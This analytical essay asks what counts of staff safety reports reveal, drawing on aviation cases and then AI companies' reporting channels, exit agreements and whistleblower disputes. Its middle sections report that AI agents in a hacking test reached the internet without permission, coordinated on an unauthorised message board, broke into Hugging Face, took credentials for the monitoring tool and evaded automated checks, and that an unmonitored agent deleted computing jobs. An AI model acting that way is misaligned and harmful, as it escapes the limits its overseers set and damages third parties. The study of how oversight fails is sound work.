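The Danish data also include a possible example of the pattern from A to B to C. Christensen gives the number of runway incursions involving private aviation:

| Year | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incursions | 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

In autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign about incursions, aimed at flying clubs, training schools, operators and air traffic control. The authority traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The number of reports more than doubled in the first full year after the campaign began, probably because more people recognised incursions and knew they had to report them. The number then fell by 83% in three years.

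Christensen interprets the fall as a gradual improvement in safety. A real fall in incursions is a simpler explanation than a loss of interest in reporting among private pilots. Pilots may have lost interest, but their willingness to report would have had to drop to about a sixth of its 2003 level while the monthly average for Danish aviation as a whole held up. Controllers also have to report runway incursions, so at an airport with a tower, an incursion could be recorded even if the pilot did not report it. However, the numbers are small and come largely from one airport, and nobody seems to have checked them against a count that did not depend on reports.

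This is also a very favourable case, because the authority had a specific plan to reduce one well-defined type of event. A total that mixed incursions with 3,600 other reports a year would have hidden both the rise and the fall.

### The Netherlands prosecutes its controllers

In the Netherlands the change went the other way. On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned its take-off from Amsterdam's Schiphol because a Boeing 747 under tow was crossing the runway. Prosecutors charged three people in the control tower: an instructor, a trainee and their assistant. A court fined two and acquitted the third. An appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

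The *Safety Evolution Guide* from CANSO, an association of air traffic control providers, gives the number of reported occurrences that air traffic control itself had caused, which a controller would have most reason to fear being blamed for. There were 45 in 2000, 36 in 2001, 26 in 2002, 27 in 2003 and 45 again in 2004. According to the guide, staff reported only "comfortable" incidents after the case and cooperated less with investigations.

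The fall from 45 to 26 is 42%, but Moxon reports in FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, put the reduction in controllers' reports at 50%. Yearly counts this small also vary by chance. If reports arrived independently at a constant rate, the counts for five years would differ by this much or more about one time in 20. So the dip is probably real, but the counts alone are not strong evidence of it.

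The timing also makes it harder to attribute the dip to the convictions. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control provider, says reports "tumbled" after the three convictions in 2002. But Houtman (2009), in *What is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, dates the final verdict to November 2002, and more than half of the fall in CANSO's figures could have come before then. Houtman, a former aviation police officer who had moved to Dutch air traffic control, places the dip in 2001 and finds it in both severe and less severe incidents. If the case caused the dip, controllers must have been reacting to the prosecution or the first ruling rather than the final one.

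The case may instead have made controllers more careful, which would have reduced N. This is hard to rule out from the counts. However, the extra care would have had to reduce N by over 40% by 2002 and then disappear by 2004. It also wouldn't explain why controllers cooperated less with investigators. Fear of reporting explains both the change in the counts and the reduced cooperation, although the evidence on cooperation comes from LVNL's side of the dispute.

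LVNL had a stake in the figures because it used them to argue for legal protection, which Dutch reporters have had since 2006. That protection can't explain the recovery, since reports were already back at 45 in 2004. Fear may have faded after the appeal ended without a sentence, or LVNL's public campaign may have reassured people, but none of the accounts offers a tested explanation.

Prosecution doesn't always have such a visible effect. Houtman asked two Dutch airlines about accidents that had led to judicial investigations, one of which ended in the sentencing of pilots. Both said they had seen no negative effect on reporting. Reports at one of them fell in 2003, but Houtman could not attribute the fall to the start of a judicial investigation. The same airline attributed a rise in reports to a campaign to encourage reporting, and acknowledged that there might have been an effect that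 the figures did not show. Houtman suggests that news and worry may spread faster among controllers, who see many different colleagues during a shift, than among pilots, who spend a shift with one. LVNL describes its experience as still one of the only reported cases of its kind among air traffic control providers. Others may have gone unpublished, but a prosecution that didn't affect reporting would be even less likely to be written up.

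The Dutch case is therefore weaker evidence than the Danish one. The two are still useful together because the number of reports moved in opposite directions, each time as expected if fear of punishment discourages people from reporting. Neither general growth in air traffic nor a general improvement in aviation safety would produce both changes.

### Boeing after the door plug

Internal reports increased much more at Boeing in 2024, but the increase is harder to interpret. On 5 January, a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had run a confidential internal reporting channel, Speak Up, since 2019. Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) states that submissions in January and February were more than 500% higher than in the same months of 2023.

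Boeing attributed the rise in reports to its efforts to encourage reporting, and told staff and the public that "increased reporting is a sign of progress toward a robust reporting culture." A spokesperson similarly credited promotion of the channel in FOX Business' *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year* (2024).

That may be part of it, but every term in the formula could have moved at the same time:

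- Willingness could have risen because managers were asking for reports, or because an accident on the news made silence feel irresponsible.
- The chance of noticing could have risen because a mechanic who had stopped paying attention to jobs done out of sequence now saw why they mattered.
- The number of reportable events could have been high for years, with the accident only drawing attention to it. If N includes concerns, the accident itself raised it, since staff had a new reason to worry.

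No disaster prompted Denmark's law, and the threefold figure covers a single type of event. Boeing has not published a breakdown of Speak Up reports by type of event.

Attention seems to have accounted for some of the surge, because reporting appears to have been highest soon after the accident. Boeing's reports were up by 220% in 2024 on 2023, according to its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). If the 2023 reports were spread evenly over the year, then reports from March to December 2024 ran at no more than about 2.6 times the 2023 level, compared with over six times in January and February.

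Reports kept rising in 2025, though. Boeing says on its website that they nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which implies a rise of up to a quarter in 2025. During 2024 the company made several changes that Reason would have recommended. Employees could follow the status of their reports, and no report went to the direct manager of the person who filed it. Nearly 160,000 employees also took training in how to identify and report hazards. Changes like these give a reason to expect a lasting rise in d and w, which attention to an accident would not.

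Reports to the regulator increased even faster. Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024) reports 126 tips to the FAA about Boeing from 5 January to the end of May, compared with 11 in all of 2023, which is about 28 times the earlier monthly rate. If growing trust in management had been the main cause of the internal surge, more people should have been content to report only within the company. It seems more likely that a serious problem, or widespread alarm about one, raised both counts. However, the starting figure of 11 was very low, and many employees will have learned from months of news coverage that the FAA was willing to listen.

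Some evidence from outside the reporting channel supports Boeing's account. An external firm surveys the Boeing employees who certify work on the FAA's behalf, and asks whether anyone has interfered with them in the past year. The share who said yes fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. The culture in this group seems to have improved, but by much less than the report count would suggest, and the improvement began before the accident. Boeing also says its rework hours improved by 25% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. If fewer things were going wrong while more people reported them, Boeing may have been moving from A towards B. However, rework is only loosely related to safety, and Boeing chose which figures to publish.

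Boeing may have to explain a fall in reports in a few years. Reports should eventually fall if production keeps improving, but they should also fall if staff lose faith in the reporting channel. A company that has told everyone that more reports are a sign of progress will find it difficult to explain a fall caused by better production.

### Changes over time and comparisons between organisations

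On this evidence, willingness to report can vary more than the number of events over a year or two. The Danish capture rate for losses of separation about tripled, Danish occurrence reports halved after the forced disclosure, and Dutch controllers' reports probably fell by around 40%, with no known change of similar size in the hazard. A company whose reports double in a year may therefore have no more problems than before. Nobody has shown the same for differences between organisations, whose hazards can differ several-fold.

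Changes in one organisation's report count are easier to interpret than differences between organisations. Suppose that R = k × N × d × w, where k is specific to each organisation and covers how it defines an event, which staff it employs and how its forms work. Dividing one company's count by another's leaves the ratio of two unknown values of k in the result, but k cancels out when a company's count this year is divided by its count last year, as long as k has stayed the same. The Danish total shows how much a change in k can matter. Reports rose 65-fold with the wider definition of an event, but threefold with the definition held constant.

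A change in one company's report count over time is therefore more informative than a comparison between companies when two conditions hold. The company must have kept its definitions and reporting channels the same, and a known event must have changed the protection for reporters but be unlikely to have changed the hazard. The evidence is stronger if the change in protection is later reversed and the count moves back. Boeing's surge meets the second condition only poorly, because an accident changes many things besides the protection for reporters.

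At AI companies, the number of events can change quickly. Air traffic in a country is much the same from one year to the next, but an AI company may test several new models in a year, each of which can fail in different ways. A yearly trend in its reports would mix changes in the models with changes in the staff's willingness to report. The comparison would have to cover a much shorter period, perhaps a few weeks before and after a new promise of confidentiality, while the same models are in testing. Even then, staff might use those weeks to report a backlog of older problems.

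A trend in report counts will not reveal a problem at an organisation where staff have always been afraid to report, because the count will be low every year. Company D, for example, could log 16 reports a year indefinitely. Comparing it with a similar company that logs far more would not prove that anything was wrong, but it might be the only thing that prompted someone to investigate.

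## What counts as a report at an AI company

A hospital can count its incident reports because staff file them in a dedicated system. AI companies have few such systems. The closest equivalent is probably the procedure OpenAI announced in September 2026, which lets any employee flag suspected misalignment. Many safety concerns never reach a system like that because staff have easier ways to raise them.

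### The routes a concern can take

Suppose an engineer notices that a model in testing has reached the internet when it should have had no access. This could come up in at least six places.

| Route | What it leaves behind | Would a count of reports include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message or conversation | Text, at most | Only if someone goes looking |
| Bug tracker | A ticket | Probably as a software fault |
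| Review before a launch or risk decision | Written comments | Only if the company counts comments |
| Review after an incident | A written account | Perhaps, but late |
| Formal channel | A case that someone tracks | Yes |
| Board | A briefing or minutes | It would mostly repeat cases from the formal channel |

The obvious first step for an employee with a safety concern is to post in the team's chat. OpenAI tells staff in its Raising Concerns Policy that normal business discussion is often the best place for safety concerns, because evaluating them takes a lot of context. If a colleague replies with a fix, the matter may end there without anyone labelling the message as a concern.

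Even serious disagreements can stay informal. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Before publishing, it had one of its Claude models check the draft, with access to internal chat channels and documents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review called the decision "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing both ways. This is good evidence that people at Anthropic speak up, but the argument may not have produced any formal reports. The review took 24 minutes, so a company could now search its chat for concerns quickly, though staff who knew about the search might write less freely.

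A ticket in a bug tracker is easier to count, but it describes what broke, which may not be what was dangerous. On 4 July 2026, heavy activity by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) crashed Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages inside OpenAI. The company opened a security incident the next day. Its security team blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the episode meant for containment or alignment. The incident was on record, but someone counting concerns about misalignment could easily have missed it.

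Reviews leave fuller records. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must ask staff for feedback on the draft. The feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and then to the board after they approve the report. At least 200 employees receive the final report unredacted. But the number of comments depends on how many people Anthropic asks and how often, because staff write them on request.

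A review after an incident can uncover warnings that nobody recorded at the time. The company then has to decide whether to add them to the count and, if so, to which month. Since these reviews follow incidents, a company with more incidents will also find more unrecorded warnings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for a retrospective only "if needed", which also leaves the company to decide whether to hold one.

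Formal channels give the clearest count of reports. According to OpenAI (2026), the company has had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024, and its Compliance team tracks every concern that comes in. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that campaigners want companies to publish statistics on how much staff use such channels. Those statistics would be useful, but they would leave out nearly everything that staff settle in chat, tickets and reviews.

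### Two reporting policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their formal channels. As of November 2025, Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), though Google's code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns. The table compares OpenAI's policy of 12 January 2026 with the reporting clause in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

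| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society | Potential noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| When a safety concern qualifies | When discussion and collaboration are not addressing it | Whenever it involves potential noncompliance |
| Who receives it | The Compliance team, directly or through the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to that officer |
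| What happens next | Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are deciding with enough information | The company investigates, and documents the report and its findings |
| Deadline | None for safety concerns; an update within 30 days for misconduct | "Promptly" |
| What the board hears | Some concerns, where appropriate | A quarterly update on reports, substantiated or not |

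The second row matters most for interpreting a count. Because OpenAI asks staff to try discussion first, the number of safety concerns that reach Compliance partly measures how often discussion fails. But staff may also go to Compliance at any time if they are unsure how to raise a concern or uncomfortable raising it.

This could make the number of reports fall as safety culture improves. In an invented example, staff voice 100 concerns in a year and discussion settles 60 of them. Staff escalate a fifth of the other 40, so Compliance receives 8. A few years later, managers listen better and discussion settles 95 out of 100. Staff also trust Compliance more and escalate four-fifths of the remaining 5, so Compliance receives 4, half as many as before.

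OpenAI's two categories also overlap. The policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, while an intentional violation of a safety policy is misconduct. If an engineer skips a required test, the category depends on whether the engineer did so intentionally, which the person reporting it may not know. Only the misconduct category comes with a formal investigation. For a safety concern, Compliance may conclude that the right people are already making the decision. The complaint from the two OpenAI employees about monitoring might have ended that way, since executives had heard it and chosen speed. It would therefore be hard to calculate the share of OpenAI's safety concerns that were substantiated, a figure the US nuclear regulator calculates for allegations.

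Anthropic's clause is narrower. An employee can use it to report a suspected breach of the company's policy, but not to report that the policy is too weak. Anthropic sets out this procedure in a separate document, which AIWI notes is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has two other safety channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, and a general forum where staff can suggest improvements. Raising a concern on a forum is easy, so a company that opened one and counted the posts would record more reports even if its culture had not changed. Adding together the reports from all three channels would mix emergencies with suggestions.

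The scope of Anthropic's clause also changes whenever the policy does. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Safeguards that would have violated the earlier rule might comply with the later one, and staff would then have less to report about novel weapons.

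OpenAI's count has a similar break. The procedure from September 2026 requires only a suspicion of misalignment, even if discussion has not failed first. Reports at OpenAI would probably have risen that autumn even if its culture had not changed. Anyone studying the trend should treat the two routes separately, just as the Danish figures could be interpreted only for a type of incident that controllers had been reporting both before and after the new law.

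### Near misses when the hazard is a model

In air traffic control, a near miss is defined by a rule about minimum distances between aircraft. Such a rule is harder to write for AI models, because testers often want to see dangerous behaviour. For example, ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, has models find and exploit weaknesses in software. Testers want an agent to break into its assigned target, but something has gone wrong if it breaks into anything else, even with the same technique. A workable definition would therefore treat it as reportable whenever a model crosses a limit that the company has set for it, such as having no internet access.

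The company would still have to decide what counts as one event. During that test, OpenAI's agents communicated through an improvised, unauthorised message board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board. This could count as one near miss, 1,200 or 70,000. Counting events with the same cause as one would keep the numbers manageable, but someone would have to establish the cause first.

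It is also unclear how minor a reportable event can be. Models in training often earn a high score in a way their developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes most cases as simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. If every case counted as a near miss, staff could not report them all. If only serious cases count, the number of reports will depend on what each employee thinks is serious.

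A bigger difference from hospitals is who can notice a problem. A nurse who nearly gives the wrong drug is there when it happens, but people see most of what an AI agent does only if a log records it and someone reads the log.

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen the traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic has since said that the discovery makes it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about. An outside tip revealed another problem on the same platforms, where contractors had used models outside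 their assigned work. In a separate case, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and that staff learned of it from the deletion itself.

While nobody knew about these problems, staff could not report them, however willing they were. In the formula for the number of reports, the chance of noticing was close to zero, so the number of reports had to be too.

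### How OpenAI missed the Hugging Face breach

In the Hugging Face breach, people missed some warning signs and failed to act on others they noticed. The table combines accounts from OpenAI, Forlini and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who dealt with the July outage |
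| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents using the board to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The Artifactory outage | The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had broken in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
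| 19–20 July | A second security alert | Investigators found that OpenAI's own agents were responsible |

The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI learned of its own role about a week later, after the victim had disclosed the attack publicly. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it still thought it might be a victim.

One reason is that OpenAI had not switched on its best monitoring for these tests. Elsewhere, it already used automated systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI tuned the systems after the incident to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred.

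People had noticed signs in both May and June, so better monitoring would not have fixed everything. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in its blog post the same day that they "should have".

Someone tracking staff reports at OpenAI in June would have seen very little of this. If the team that spotted the agents in May recorded what it saw, the count was one. If the team only told colleagues, the count was zero, the same as at a company whose agents had stayed within their limits. A low count is reassuring only if the company can tell that it would have noticed a problem.

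It is less clear what the episode shows about OpenAI's safety culture. A more careful company would probably not have left the monitors off during a test of hacking ability. But the staff who decided in June that the alert was not serious may never have seen anything like it. They looked into the alert and made a judgement, rather than ignoring it or being afraid to pass it on. Either way, counting reports would not have revealed the mistake.

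### Whether automated alerts belong in the count

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company can learn of a potential safety incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator, the press or a review of activity on its platform. The same response plan covers all of them, which is sensible because the danger is the same whoever spots it. But a count that combines every source would be a poor guide to whether staff speak up.

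An automated alert is raised without anyone deciding to report, and the number of alerts depends on how sensitive the monitor is. Suppose a company has 20 staff reports in a year with no automated monitoring, then 10 staff reports and 500 alerts the next year. Its total has risen about 25-fold while staff reports have halved. Even that drop might be harmless, because employees have no reason to report something the monitor has already caught.

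A large number of alerts can also reveal little harm. After Anthropic discovered the gap in its filters, it used a model to search everything that people had typed on the affected platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A board would have learned almost nothing about danger or candour from counting the 1,197 alerts as reports.

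It would be just as wrong to ignore alerts. They are one of the few sources of evidence about how many events there were to notice, and a company's choice of what to monitor partly reflects its culture. The best solution is to count alerts separately and record what people did about each one. The alert of 27 June would then appear as one alert, one investigation and one decision to continue. OpenAI has since changed the default for the most severe alerts, so staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The time from an alert to a pause is easy to measure, and it reflects safety culture more closely than the number of alerts does, because the company gives something up when it pauses.

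Automated monitors cannot replace staff reports, partly because a capable model may interfere with the monitors. The agents in the Hugging Face incident obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. According to the same article, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated checks but made less effort to avoid humans. Fewer alerts could therefore mean that models have learned to avoid triggering them. Legal reporting duties may not cover what monitors miss, since the EU's duties apply once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal use only.

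### What to divide by

Even with a clear definition of a report, an AI company's reporting rate depends on how it measures exposure. The company could divide the number of reports by the number of staff, the number of models it trains or tests, or the number of agent-hours, where one agent-hour is one AI agent working for an hour. When a company is growing fast, the rate can rise by one measure and fall by another. The figures below are invented.

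| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 90 | |
| Staff | 1,000 | 1,500 | |
| Models tested | 4 | 10 | |
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 20 million | |
| **Reports per 100 staff** | 4 | 6 | Up 50% |
| **Reports per model** | 10 | 9 | Down 10% |
| **Reports per million agent-hours** | 40 | 4.5 | Down 89% |

The same 90 reports could support different conclusions. Someone who believes that more reports mean a healthier culture could cite the first rate as evidence that staff are speaking up more, while someone who believes that more reports mean more trouble could cite the third as evidence that the company's agents have become much safer.

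For concerns about what people do, such as a manager cutting a test short, it makes sense to count reports per staff member, but the company has to decide who counts as staff. OpenAI's policy covers its extended workforce, such as contractors, but OpenAI asks them to take concerns to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees. If a company with 5,000 employees also counted 50,000 contractors, its reporting rate could fall to about an eleventh of its previous level, because most of the contractors would report elsewhere.

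The number of models is closer to the source of the danger, but models are hard to count. A company may train many versions of one model and never release some of them. The main model behind the Hugging Face breach was one of several that OpenAI was training purely for research. A rate of reports per public release would have counted the reports about that model but not the model itself.

The most natural way to measure misbehaviour by models is per agent-hour, since every hour of work is another opportunity for something to go wrong. However, some hours are much riskier than others. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Hours spent on impossible tasks were evidently more dangerous than hours spent on easy ones. A company could therefore lower its rate of misbehaviour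 by running its agents for millions of extra hours on routine work.

People's attention does not grow with agent-hours, either. In the invented example, there are 1,000 agent-hours per employee in the first year and more than 13,000 in the second. Even if the agents behaved as before and staff were just as candid, reports per agent-hour would probably fall, because each employee could look at a much smaller share of what the agents did. The 89% drop might therefore mean that the agents were safer or that nobody was watching them. To tell which, the company would need to know what share of those hours a person or a working monitor had checked.

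## How secrecy contracts and fear of retaliation change what is reported

Contracts that limit what staff can say and fear of retaliation from managers may both discourage people at an AI company from reporting a problem. The two can push the number of internal reports in opposite directions, although people often describe both as "silencing".

A *non-disclosure agreement* is a contract that forbids sharing specified information. A *non-disparagement clause* forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism reveals nothing secret. Both mainly limit what people can tell outsiders, so an engineer who has signed both can usually still tell a manager that a test was inadequate. *Retaliation* is harm to a person's job, pay or standing because they raised a concern, and fear of it can stop the engineer from telling even the manager.

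A secrecy contract that blocks external reports might increase internal ones, since someone who can't go to a journalist may go to the compliance team instead. But this effect is probably small, because most people who report externally have already reported internally. *AI Companies*, a campaign page from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures for 2021 showing that three-quarters of the people who received the agency's whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns internally. If the same were true at an AI company, a contract that blocked 20 external reports would add at most five internal ones. However, award recipients are an unusual group, and their cases concern securities law rather than AI.

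A new employee who has to sign a contract promising never to criticise the company in public may conclude that criticism is unwelcome in private too.

| | Effect on internal reports | Effect on external reports |
|---|---|---|
| Contract blocks talk with outsiders | Slightly up | Down |
| Contract signals that criticism is unwelcome | Down | Down |
| Staff fear retaliation for reporting internally | Down | Up if they go to a regulator instead, down if they keep quiet |

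### Why the total can hide the effect of fear

Fear of retaliation probably most affects reports that implicate leaders. An engineer may be thanked for reporting that a model escaped its test environment, but reporting that an executive left the monitoring off means accusing someone with power over the engineer's career. Many of the most serious concerns at an AI company implicate leaders, because executives decide how fast to test and what to monitor.

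Suppose staff notice 95 minor events and 5 serious ones in a year. They report a minor event with probability 0.5 and a serious one with probability 0.05, so the expected number of reports is 95 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.05 = 47.75. If the company then convinces staff that they can safely report serious events, and the probability of reporting one rises to 0.5, the expected number becomes 50.

| Situation | Minor reports | Serious reports | Total |
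|---|---|---|---|
| Staff fear reporting serious events | 47.5 | 0.25 | 47.75 |
| The fear goes away | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| The fear returns, but a new form makes minor events easier to report | 57 | 0.25 | 57.25 |

Between the first and second rows, serious reports rise tenfold while the total rises by less than 5%. Nobody would notice that change, since chance alone would typically move the total by about five reports in either direction. In the third row, the probability of reporting a minor event has risen to 0.6, and the total is the highest of the three even though the company has lost nine-tenths of its serious reports.

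Counting serious reports separately would help. The company has a 77% chance of going a whole year without one if employees fear retaliation, compared with 3% if they don't. But a company that had no serious events would also have no serious reports, so a board would need other evidence that there had been something to report.

The probabilities in the example are invented, and the evidence that fear suppresses serious reports most is mixed. Dutch controllers reportedly limited their reports to "comfortable" incidents after the prosecution, which fits the example, but Houtman found that reports of severe and less severe incidents both fell. Some serious events are also hard to hide, such as an outage that much of the company has noticed. Whether people report an event may depend more on whom the report would blame than on how severe the event was.

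### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an unusually strict agreement. Piper, as quoted by the blogger Willison, wrote that it forbade them from ever criticising the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Employees who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that was probably worth millions of dollars.

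Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called it embarrassing, and said he had not known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then reported that Vox had obtained documents containing such terms, signed by Altman and other senior executives. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the provision.

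On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the company was releasing most of them from the clauses and had notified current staff. In a statement that Quartz quotes, OpenAI promised to remove the clauses from its standard departure paperwork. It made an exception for agreements in which each side had promised not to disparage the other.

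OpenAI may never have cancelled anyone's equity, but the threat could still influence employees who believed it. When deciding whether to sign, they could not have known that the company would not carry it out.

The agreements probably had little direct effect on the number of internal reports. They applied to departing employees, who would soon have no reason to file reports inside the company. Many current employees would not have seen the terms until they left, and those who had signed could not warn them. The terms could therefore have discouraged most staff only after Vox published them, about a week before OpenAI began withdrawing them.

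The agreements did more damage to outside evidence. Because the terms were secret, an outsider who noticed before May 2024 that few former employees criticised OpenAI could easily have concluded, wrongly, that most had left satisfied. Once released from the agreements, former staff could speak more freely, so public criticism might have increased without any change in safety or culture. The nuclear regulator treats many external reports as a possible sign of fear inside a plant. Applying that practice here would have been misleading, because some of the increase would have come from the change in the contracts.

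A count of internal reports from that period would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI opened its anonymous hotline in April 2024, a month before it dropped the clauses. If reports rose that summer, staff might have been responding to the hotline, the change in the contracts, the publicity or the company's newest models.

### "Right to Warn" and the complaint to the SEC

Employees still had duties of confidentiality after non-disparagement clauses were removed. In an open letter published on 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies argued that they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments did not oversee them effectively. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protections did not cover many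 of the risks that worried them because those protections focused on illegal acts.

According to TechRepublic, the letter asked companies not to retaliate against people who speak up and to support "a culture of open criticism". It also asked for a verifiably anonymous process that staff could use to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. A single submission could be both an internal and an external report, so a company would need to decide in advance how to count it.

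The list of signatories is some evidence of fear. Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’* counts five former OpenAI employees who gave their names and two who did not, a current and a former Google DeepMind employee, and four current OpenAI employees who all stayed anonymous. The current OpenAI employees may have feared retaliation or just wanted to avoid publicity, but the contrast with their former colleagues suggests that depending on OpenAI for a job made a difference.

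In a letter dated 1 July 2024, representatives of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's contracts illegally restricted its workers from warning about risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter referred to a formal complaint the whistleblowers had already filed. According to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*, they alleged that OpenAI had required employees to waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation, and they wanted the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement.

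These allegations go further than the dispute over criticism. An employee banned from criticizing the company publicly can still report concerns privately to a regulator, but a contract that discourages such reports removes one of the main checks on an internal reporting system.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who has campaigned against restrictive contracts for over a decade, took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms. He also asked how many employee requests to disclose information to federal authorities the company had received since 2023, and whether it had allowed each disclosure. The answer would be hard to interpret, because zero requests might mean that nobody had anything to disclose or that nobody wanted to tell their employer they planned to contact the government.

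### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, though on a smaller scale. In a 2024 statement on the forum LessWrong, its cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had come to see that this routine use conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June.

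McCandlish first said that anyone who had signed an agreement was free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. A reader objected that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade people to mention them. In a follow-up, McCandlish said that people could now talk about having signed even if a non-disclosure term had prevented it, but that Anthropic would still honour its other obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

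Severance agreements and employment contracts should affect internal reports differently. A severance agreement binds someone who is leaving, as OpenAI's exit terms did. A clause in an employment contract applies from the first day, so it could make current staff more cautious. Anthropic had clauses in both, but has not said how many people signed each.

Anyone with concerns about an agreement could email Anthropic's human resources department. This is a normal arrangement, but it requires people worried about a promise to stay silent to identify themselves to the company that asked for it.

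### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Several OpenAI employees have said they lost their jobs over safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

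Aschenbrenner gave a different account in a podcast interview two months later, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or algorithmic secrets. A few colleagues and leaders read it, and most told him it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. Human resources then gave him an official warning, and he learned that leaders were very unhappy that he had gone to the board.

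Several months later, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner over a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. He said that he had removed anything sensitive from it and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. He also said the company told him it would have given him only a warning for sharing the document if he had not sent the memo to the board. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

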